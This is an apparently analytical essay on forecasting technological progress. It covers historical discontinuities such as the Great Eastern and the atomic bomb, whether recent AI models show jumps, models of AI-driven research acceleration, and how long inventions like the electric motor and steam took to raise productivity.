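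The intercontinental missile of 1957 is an even purer case, because for a missile range and speed are almost the same thing. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees needs an average horizontal speed of

$$\sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

to travel a distance $R$, where $g$ is now the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing that is about 13,000 kilometres an hour, some 25 times the speed of an airliner that held the record in 1945. So the first missile to get across was certain to shatter the record. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this. The jump would have surprised only people who were watching the crossing record.

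The *Great Eastern*, designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship when it entered the water in 1858. There is no long series for civilian ships, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. Extending their growth as an exponential puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially. Their tonnage $T$ fits a hyperbola, in which

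$$\frac{1}{T^3} = a - bt,$$

where $t$ is the year and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The right-hand side reaches zero in about 1869, when $T$ becomes infinite. On this curve a ship of any size whatever is due by 1869, so one launched in 1858 can be at most 11 years early. A similar curve for weight gives 13.

A longer ship appeared in 1899 and one with more internal volume in 1901, so the actual lead was about four decades. That fits neither the answer of 400 years nor the one that implied infinitely large ships in 1869. Nuño Sempere's independent check in *Discontinuous Progress* also found a jump of about 40 years, using length alone.

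### What makes a record jump

New physics explains the jump made by the atomic bomb, and probably the one in superconductors in 1987. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, but then a new family of ceramics raised the record above 90. Thresholds explain the jumps made by the aeroplane and the missile. The effect of heavy spending is harder to assess. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, but Grace doubts that this made the bomb so powerful, since any working bomb would have been. On that view, the money mostly made the bomb arrive sooner. Similarly, the second Atlantic telegraph came eight years after the first had failed, largely because its promoter, Cyrus Field, struggled to find backers.

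Some jumps come from measuring something that few people were trying to improve. The Paris Gun fired shells 40 kilometres into the air in 1918, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels. Germany built it to frighten Parisians, and armies had little reason to fire ordinary artillery so high. Across the whole study, Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps, robust or not, in measures of product features such as a ship's size, against 0.7 in all other measures. By contrast, the speed record for Atlantic liners rose in small steps while shipping lines competed for it. AI developers compete intensely on benchmarks, so if this pattern holds, their scores should also rise fairly smoothly.

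A jump in a record may matter little to the people who use the technology. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The atomic bomb was not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 it cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 including the cost of the project. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough and leaves out the cost of casings for ordinary bombs. The bomb's low weight still mattered enormously, because it allowed one aircraft to destroy a city.

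The reverse also happens. Penicillin transformed medicine, yet AI Impacts found no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling.

Jumps may matter most as a sign that the rate of progress has changed. Grace saw a sharp change of rate in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace made the count quickly and thinks someone should check it, but it suggests that a forecaster who sees a jump should expect more fast progress.

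### Has AI made a jump?

No AI advance has yet shown a jump of even ten years by this method. AI Impacts tested two AI trends. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that the most noticeable point, in 2008, was only four years ahead of the trend. The second test was of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom. It was also a few years ahead. The chess result is much better evidence, because there had been only two earlier ImageNet contests.

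Go is an obvious omission from AI Impacts' published case studies. AI Impacts singled it out for investigation when it asked the public for cases, and wanted the ratings adjusted for hardware. The adjustment matters because a raw rating would combine the effects of better methods and a bigger computer. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that first beat a professional, in 2015, used more than a thousand processors.

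Every two years, the CASP contest tests how well programs can predict a protein's folded shape. On the hardest proteins, the best entrant's typical score stayed around 40 out of 100 for about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold systems raised it to nearly 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. This looks like a jump, but its size is hard to estimate because the formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, which was close to zero. If the true rate before 2018 was half a point a year, the first gain of about 18 points came about 34 years early. If the rate was a tenth of a point a year, the same gain came about 178 years early. The proteins changed from contest to contest, so we can't determine from the scores which rate is right.

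Today's models present the opposite problem, because the earlier rate of progress is so high. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a long-run pace of one doubling in time horizons every 196 days. At that pace, ten years of growth is nearly 19 doublings, a factor of about 400,000. To count as even a moderate jump, the five-hour horizon of January 2026 would have had to rise suddenly to two million hours, or a thousand years of full-time work. AI could therefore change very abruptly by any ordinary standard and still not appear on AI Impacts' list.

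Months are a more sensible unit for measuring AI jumps. The best candidate for a jump so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026 so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The evidence for a jump is strongest in exploiting known software weaknesses. Companies also reported far more new weaknesses after April, but they had up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching, so some of that increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model.

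Mythos also shows how progress can look more sudden when it is measured by whether a model crosses a threshold. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. *How good is Mythos?* notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. The change from zero completed attacks to one was therefore a gain of four steps over that attempt.

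Mythos may instead mark the start of a faster trend. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled since October 2025, as METR concluded, the company is now roughly a year ahead of its old trend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

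An earlier break came when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight possible curves fit four measures of AI ability. For three of the measures, the best fit was a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. Grace found the same combination in older technologies. But several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so there may have been no jump at all, as with the *Great Eastern*.

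The mathematics of 2026 is the most tempting candidate for a sudden jump and the hardest to measure. Before this year AI had solved none of the Millennium problems, so there is no earlier trend to extrapolate. There is also no agreed scale of difficulty that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Counting published results doesn't help much, because the count depends on how much compute a company uses and when it chooses to release the results. The mathematical index in Epoch AI's study does have an earlier trend, but it uses exam and contest questions with known answers. Its rise is consistent with, but doesn't prove, that AI's ability improved steadily until it was sufficient for famous open problems, as aircraft improved until they could cross the ocean.

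To find out, researchers would need to choose a list of open problems in advance, have mathematicians rate their difficulty, and give successive models the same compute to attempt them. They would also need to grade partial progress, because otherwise every model before the first success would score zero. Some of this is still possible in retrospect. Older models finished training before the 2026 proofs were published, so researchers could give them the same problems and see how far each one gets.

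## Where inventions come from and what slows them

Trend lines and sudden jumps show how fast techniques have improved, but not why. Many forecasts of rapid change assume that AI will take over inventing. To judge those forecasts, we need to know what has held human inventors back and whether more thinking would have helped.

### Knowing why and knowing how

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, divides useful knowledge into two kinds. *Propositional* knowledge describes regularities in nature and explains why something works. *Prescriptive* knowledge consists of practical instructions for making it work, such as a drawing or a recipe. The blog Conversable Economist (2025) quotes these definitions from the Nobel committee. For example, the fact that air has weight is propositional knowledge, and the plan of a pump is prescriptive.

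In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) argues that each kind of knowledge leads to more of the other. The steam engine is a good example. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli discovered that the atmosphere exerts pressure. Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump and showed how hard the air pushes on a vessel once the air inside has been removed. Denis Papin, who had worked with air pumps, realised that steam could create a vacuum in place of the pump. When steam cools in a closed cylinder, it condenses to about a 1,600th of its volume, leaving a partial vacuum under the piston, and the atmosphere pushes the piston down.

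The force is $F = pA$, where $p$ is the air pressure and $A$ is the area of the piston. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, which pumped water out of a coal mine, had a cylinder about 53 centimetres across, so $A$ was about 0.22 square metres. At 101,000 newtons per square metre, a perfect vacuum would have given a force of about 22,000 newtons, the weight of 2.3 tonnes. The real engine produced perhaps half that. Someone who didn't know that air presses on things would have had little reason to look for power in a cooling cylinder.

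The engine then changed science. In an interview in Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), Mokyr says that science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science. Sadi Carnot, James Joule and Rudolf Clausius worked out the laws of thermodynamics partly by studying engines. One result is that the share of heat an engine can turn into work is at most

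$$1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h},$$

where $T_h$ is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and $T_c$ the temperature at which it gives off waste heat, both in kelvin. An engine that uses steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C can never exceed 26 percent, however well someone builds it. Here theory supplies the limit $L$ of an S-curve. The formula also shows how to raise the limit, which is to run the engine hotter. Rudolf Diesel, who had studied thermodynamics, did this by burning fuel inside the cylinder.

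Mokyr gives other examples of new instruments leading to new science. Joseph Jackson Lister's microscope lens of 1830 removed the blur and coloured fringes that had spoiled earlier images, which let biologists see bacteria clearly. X-ray crystallography, which helped reveal the structure of DNA, has led to more than 20 Nobel prizes.

A feedback loop like this can keep going, and Mokyr thinks it explains why growth became continuous. In the Nobel committee's figures, income per person less than doubled between 1300 and 1700, a growth rate of under 0.2 percent a year. Since 1800 it has risen eight- to tenfold, or about 1 percent a year. Mokyr also thinks growth required a cultural change, because people had to become willing to say that Aristotle, or their own grandfathers, had been wrong.

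Other historians give more weight to prices. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen points out that early steam engines burned so much coal that they were worth running only where coal was very cheap. Torricelli was Italian, Guericke German and Papin French, but the engine became a commercial success in Britain, which had flooded coal mines. Allen's argument explains well why the engine spread where it did. It is compatible with Mokyr's, since Britain had cheap coal long before anyone understood atmospheric pressure.

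### Large inventions and small ones

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Mokyr distinguishes *macroinventions*, radical new ideas without clear precedent, from *microinventions*, the small steps that make an existing technique cheaper, stronger or easier to use. Macroinventions include Newcomen's steam engine and the hot-air balloon of 1783, which let people fly for the first time but had almost no effect on the economy. Mokyr argues that radical ideas remain curiosities without microinventions to improve them, and that small improvements eventually run out unless new radical ideas appear.

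Small steps can add up to large gains. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall published monthly reports on how much water each steam engine raised per bushel of coal. Engineers compared designs and copied the best, and the average engine's performance roughly tripled over the next three decades.

The economist Nathan Rosenberg thought that historians paid too little attention to progress made through small improvements. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), he notes that American power stations needed almost seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1900 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s. That is an improvement of about 3.4 percent a year over some sixty years, yet hardly anyone could name the inventions responsible. It came from many modest changes, such as better alloys, higher steam pressures and larger boilers. Rosenberg also described *learning by using*. Airlines,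 for example, learned how long jet engines could safely go between overhauls only by flying them for years.

In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla argues that every made thing descends from an earlier made thing. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, for example, had predecessors. People in India had long used a pair of rollers to squeeze the seeds out of cotton, and American planters already had machines of that type. Whitney's version used wire teeth, which could clean the short-fibred cotton that the rollers couldn't. Basalla thinks inventions look more sudden than they were because people forget the predecessors, make heroes of inventors, and assume that a device with revolutionary effects must have been revolutionary itself.

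The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, can be described as either a sudden breakthrough or an incremental step. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and it changed the field within a few years. But its central mechanism, attention, had appeared in translation systems in 2014, and the new design mainly removed the recurrent networks used with it.

The disagreement affects what AI would have to be able to do to speed up technological progress. Toby Ord's objection, that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields, is much more serious if progress depends on macroinventions. If Rosenberg and Basalla are right, an AI that can only make small improvements to existing techniques could still speed up technology a great deal by making enormous numbers of them.

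### Why the same progress takes more research

The best-known measurement of how hard invention has become is by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They split the growth of a technology into two factors:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}.$$

Research productivity is the percentage improvement per year for each unit of research effort. Effort is measured by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. This number therefore includes spending on equipment, converted into the number of salaries it could have paid.

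In their clearest case, computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of components on a chip kept growing at about 35 percent a year only because companies kept hiring. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of more than 18. If progress were strictly proportional to research effort, a staff the size of the one in the early 1970s would now improve chips by about 2 percent a year, the same rate as American corn yields.

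Research productivity across the American economy has halved about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Between 1930 and 2015, research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 16 years, and economic growth slowed.

Part of this decline depends on what counts as an equal step. In 1971 doubling the components on a chip meant adding about 2,300, and by the 2010s it meant adding billions. Measured by components added per researcher, research productivity has soared. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because economists measure growth in living standards that way, which is reasonable if the question is whether living standards will keep growing at the same rate. But a decline in percentage terms doesn't prove that researchers are finding fewer or poorer ideas.

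*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling around 80-fold in 60 years. The trend is called *Eroom's law*, "Moore" spelled backwards, because it is the opposite of Moore's law.

During those years, it became possible for a chemist to make perhaps 800 times as many candidate molecules in a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Scannell and colleagues give several reasons why the number of new drugs did not rise similarly. A new drug must compete with every good drug already on the market, most of which are now cheap. Regulators become more cautious after each disaster and seldom relax. Companies also came to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules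 against a single target, which may be a poor way to predict what will help a patient. If so, the industry sped up steps that were already fast, but finding out what works in people remained about as slow as before.

### Mokyr's taller ladders

Economists often make the pessimistic case by saying that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit. Mokyr replies that science builds taller and taller ladders, and that the best fruit may be near the top of the tree. His lecture text, as quoted by Conversable Economist, gives the example of the laser, which came out of physics and became a research tool in dozens of fields. In 2015 it allowed physicists to detect gravitational waves, which Einstein had predicted a century earlier.

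Research tools do improve, but Bloom and colleagues' figures already include the effect. A chip researcher in the 2010s had far better computers and microscopes than one in 1971, but contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate of chip density. Mokyr's reply that better tools help research fits new fields better than old ones. The price of DNA sequencing fell faster than that of chips because new methods replaced the old one. Mokyr also cites the argument that individual firms may run out of ideas but are replaced by young firms with new ideas. Economy-wide figures should include new fields and new firms, though, and research productivity falls in those figures too.

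Eroom's law offers some support for Mokyr. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found that drug approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and began to rise. They credited much of this to better information, including human genetics, which helps companies choose targets that matter in a disease. The improvement came after about sixty years of decline and relied on one of the fastest-improving technologies on record.

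Mokyr is hopeful about AI as a research tool and calls it "a fabulous RA", or research assistant. One of his examples is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. When DeepMind announced them in 2023, laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of them. GNoME greatly increased the number of candidates, but someone still has to make and test each material.

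### If AI does the research

If ideas are getting harder to find, one answer is vastly more research effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is likely to supply it, and that this would probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

They compare the growth of human and AI research effort. The world's human research effort grows by at most about 4 percent a year. For AI, they estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many equally able AI researchers each year.

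MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, since an increase of 2,400 percent is 600 times an increase of 4 percent. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio. AI effort would double every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort would double about 80 times as often.

The tenfold figure is the least certain part. It rests partly on the falling price of GPT-3.5-level answers and partly on a rule that doubling the effective compute used in training halves the cost of running a model. According to a footnote in the same paper, halving the running cost of language models may take four times the training compute. In that case, a tenfold gain in effective training compute would yield only a threefold gain in running efficiency, and the AI workforce would grow about eightfold a year, which is still very fast.

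To turn effort into progress, they use a standard growth equation:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A/A$ its growth rate, $S$ the research effort and $\alpha$ a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, which they set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so a hundred times as many researchers produce only about 32 times the progress. The exponent $\beta$, which they set at 2.4 using Bloom and colleagues' data, makes advances harder as technology improves. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology's growth rate settles at $0.75 \times 4/2.4 = 1.25$ percent a year.

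Making a century of progress in a decade means progressing at ten times the present rate for ten years. Reaching that rate immediately takes $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5, times the present research effort. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to keep growing by about 40 percent a year. That multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, to about 620 times the present effort. If effort builds up gradually instead, it has to roughly double every year, reaching about a thousand times the present effort by the end of the decade.

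| Research effort | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers now | 4 percent | 1.5 times |
| Needed for a century in a decade | 2 times | about 1,000 times |
| Needed, with an allowance for physical limits | 2.5 times | 10,000 times |
| AI after parity, conservative case | 5 times | 10 million times |
| AI after parity, aggressive case | 25 times | 100 trillion times |

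The conservative case assumes that developers can no longer scale up training and that no software feedback loop takes off. Even so, the equation puts technology at about 50 times its starting level after ten years, equal to more than 300 years of progress at today's rate. This argument is consistent with ideas getting harder to find, since ten million times the effort yields only 50 times the technology.

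The decade of rapid progress depends on AI first reaching *parity*, the point at which it can collectively do almost all the thinking involved in research and contributes as much as all human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider parity likely within two decades and quite possible much sooner.

The aggressive case also needs a software feedback loop, to which they give roughly even odds. Their example of a loop that failed is the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved researchers time, including those designing the next photocopier, but far too little to sustain the loop. For AI progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the quality of the software.

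### Experiments, trials and chips

MacAskill and Moorhouse's basic equation treats research as thinking. But researchers also need laboratories, materials and time for experiments to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into cognitive work $C$ and physical inputs $P$:

$$S = C^{0.7}P^{0.3}.$$

If $P$ stays fixed, cognitive work has to grow about 43 percent faster than before to have the same effect. The required increase rises from about a thousandfold to roughly ten-thousandfold, and even the conservative case exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

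Much depends on the form of that equation. It assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. Suppose that thinking and experiments are harder to substitute for each other, and combine like this:

$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.7}{C} + \dfrac{0.3}{P}}.$$

The weights are the same, and with $C = P = 1$ both equations give $S = 1$. If $C$ grows without limit while $P$ stays at 1, the first term in the denominator vanishes and physical inputs become the bottleneck, so $S$ never exceeds $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. Progress then runs at most $3.3^{0.75}$, or about 2.5, times as fast as today. At that rate, a century of progress takes at least forty years, even if ideas don't get any harder to find.

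We can't tell from past data which equation is right, because nobody has ever had a million times more thinking than experiments to go with it. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a similar difficulty, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. If progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, because much research has to be done in sequence, then ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. Since effort builds up over the decade, the decade brings about 70 years of progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on this model the case "no longer seems clear".

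They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Some fields, such as mathematics and computer science, need few experiments, and overall progress is an average across fields. AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning each experiment and analysing the data, and simulations could replace some experiments. Society would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and eventually robots to run them.

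The point about averages is weaker than it sounds because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse mention, a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when its productivity rises. If proofs become almost free, people will spend little on them, and further gains in mathematics will add little to average living standards. Given the results of 2026, a century of mathematical progress in a decade is quite possible, but it wouldn't bring a century of medical progress.

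Better experiments are a stronger reply, and drug trials show how they can help and where they fall short. The American company Moderna and government scientists settled on the design of a Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Testing and manufacture took more than 99 percent of that time, so a faster designer could have saved two days at most. But vaccine trials usually take years, and this one took months because governments paid for factories in advance and companies overlapped stages they normally run one after another. The process could still have been somewhat faster. The US regulator met to discuss Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, partly because of a rule requiring 15 days' notice.

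Most trials can't go that fast. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers have to wait five years. AI could still increase the number of useful drugs without shortening trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI chose candidates well enough that three in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such delays would postpone the century in a decade but not prevent it. That is right if companies can run enough trials side by side, though patients would still have to wait longer for new drugs.

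Researchers in AI test an idea by training a model with it, so compute is the $P$ in the equation. AI systems that do research also run on compute, and a chip running one of them can't run its experiments at the same time. The software feedback loop that Kokotajlo expects needs AI to get much more out of each experiment, because the stock of chips barely grows in so short a time.

### What laboratories reported in 2026

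The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up research comes from AI companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning across the whole process of developing a better model. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's own index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

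This is striking because AI was already doing so much of the programming. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI produces more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, and that the share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. According to Decrypt, about 88 percent of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If writing code had been the bottleneck, such a large change should have sped up the whole process. Some of the effect may come later, since a model released in October depends on research from months earlier.

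Speeding up one part of a process may save little time overall, as an earlier Google result shows. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, made a key part of Gemini's software 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by about 1 percent. A part that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time, so this part must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the total. Even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5 percent.

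Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, seemed to say something different on 29 November. Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. The interview gives no figure for the effect, and the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is the newspaper's paraphrase.

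The two statements can both be true. AI may have helped more with the later models than with Argon, and Google could release four versions of a model in five weeks without improving its best one faster. Google also had reasons to emphasise different things. In October it was arguing that a new model was safe to release, while in November investors were worried about the nearly $205 billion its parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The October finding deserves more weight because it refers to a measured trend. Kavukcuoglu also said earlier in November that AI agents controlled only part of the compute used to train the next Gemini, and that people still decided the direction.

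Anthropic may be further along. METR's rough estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, is the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up progress somewhere. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of $\lambda$, doubling the pace takes $2^{1/0.75}$, or about 2.5, times the research effort. That is a large contribution from AI, but a tenfold pace would take 21.5 times the effort, and METR's estimate covers one company's software rather than technology as a whole.

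In November, Hong tested models on Epoch AI's own work, and none of them passed. The results help explain why the effect isn't larger. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Epoch's work is mostly analysis and writing, so these results may understate what AI can do when a computer can check the answer.

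The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A laboratory that used them to choose which results to build on would therefore often choose the wrong ones. Where no automatic check exists, a person still has to choose, and adding a thousand AI researchers would mostly increase the number of results that person has to review.

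## How long inventions take to change the economy

AI could produce many inventions without raising living standards much, because people still have to put the inventions to use. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the electric motor to explain why computers had so far done little for output per worker. His paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is a generator) explained why American factories got the main benefits of electricity only some forty years after Edison opened his power station, when owners rebuilt their factories around it. Such spending on new buildings, skills and organisation is called *complementary investment*. David's longer companion paper, *Computer and Dynamo*, stresses that such a transition depends on the circumstances, so it need not take forty years.

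### One shaft, then many motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks: all the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, one breakdown could stop a whole room, and the holes for belts between floors helped fires spread.

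Manufacturers first used electric motors in 1883, but until 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower. When more powerful motors became available, owners put them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts.

During the 1890s some factories changed to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors sharing 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. A department could stop its machines without stopping anyone else's. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but fuel made up about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so total costs fell by at most about 0.75 percent.

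The last step was *unit drive*, with a motor on every machine. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, whereas machines sharing a motor did not all work hard at once. But unit drive removed the need for shafts, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Enthusiasts probably wrote many of those reports, but even a fraction of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

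The main benefit of electric power in factories was public knowledge by 1901, but the change took nearly thirty more years. Electricity supplied about 5 percent of factory power at the turn of the century, 25 percent in 1909, and 78 percent in 1929.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay mainly to the old factories. An owner whose steam-powered plant still worked had to compare its running costs with the full cost of a new plant, including the building, and keeping the old one was often cheaper. Grid power also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914–17, when large regional utilities replaced small local ones. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms could design new plants for unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor.

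The effect on productivity was then very large. By Devine's figures, output per hour of factory work rose 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and 72 percent between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

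Changes in the labor market were another common cause, alongside electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. David and Wright think the surge came from electricity and these labor market changes together, so electricity alone might have produced a smaller one.

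The delay also depends on where one starts counting. For electricity, it is about forty years from Edison's power station but less than ten from the arrival of cheap grid power. For AI, a forty-year delay would have ended in 1996 if it began when researchers named the field in 1956. It would end in 2052 if it began with AlexNet in 2012, and in 2062 if it began with ChatGPT in 2022.

### Steam took longer, for a different reason

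James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam then added to British output per worker. His method, growth accounting, can be written as

$$\text{contribution} = s \times k + c,$$

where $s$ is the share of national income earned by steam engines, $k$ is the yearly growth in steam power per worker, and $c$ is the yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of national income. Between 1760 and 1800, $s$ was 0.1 percent and $k$ was 4.3 percent, so the first term comes to about 0.004 percentage points a year. The second adds 0.005. Forty years of this raised output per worker by less than half of one percent.

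The table gives his totals, which include railways from 1830. It also gives the figures he quotes for American computers, software and telecommunications, which economists calculated in a similar way.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
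| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers and telecoms, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Crafts put steam's delay at about 80 years, and the abstract of his 2004 version puts steam's peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's engine. Neither version counts indirect benefits, such as industries moving closer together because steam power meant they no longer had to be near rivers. Crafts thinks these benefits also came mostly after 1850, so including them would probably strengthen his conclusion about timing.

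Steam power was slow to change the economy mainly because early engines were inefficient. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower and Watt's about 12.5, while water wheels burned none. As late as 1830, Britain got no more power from steam than from water. High-pressure engines cut coal use to about 5 pounds by the middle of the century, but they needed stronger boilers, which took decades to develop.

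Most factories took a long time to use electric motors well, even after good ones existed, mostly because they had to reorganise. Steam's 80 years mostly reflect slow improvement in the technology, whereas AI is improving very fast. An argument that AI will take decades should therefore rest on the history of the electric motor, not steam.

### How long countries wait

Historians picked steam and electricity as cases because they are interesting. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses a broader sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

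In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended this approach to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average delay of 41 years. The average was 119 years for steam and motor ships, 49 for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet.

These delays are estimates, because records often start long after a technology arrived. The researchers infer the arrival date from the shape of the technology's growth curve. Use of a new technology grows very quickly at first and then more slowly, so if it is still climbing steeply in one country and flattening in another, the country with the steeper climb probably started later. The method needs good data, and only 57 percent of the country-and-technology pairs gave estimates that were both plausible and precise.

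Fink and colleagues also fitted a trend. If $D$ is the delay in years and $v$ the year of invention, then

$$\ln D = 4.35 - 0.0111\,(v - 1820).$$

An invention made 62 years after another takes half as long to change the economy. By this formula, the delay for something invented in 2022 is about eight years.

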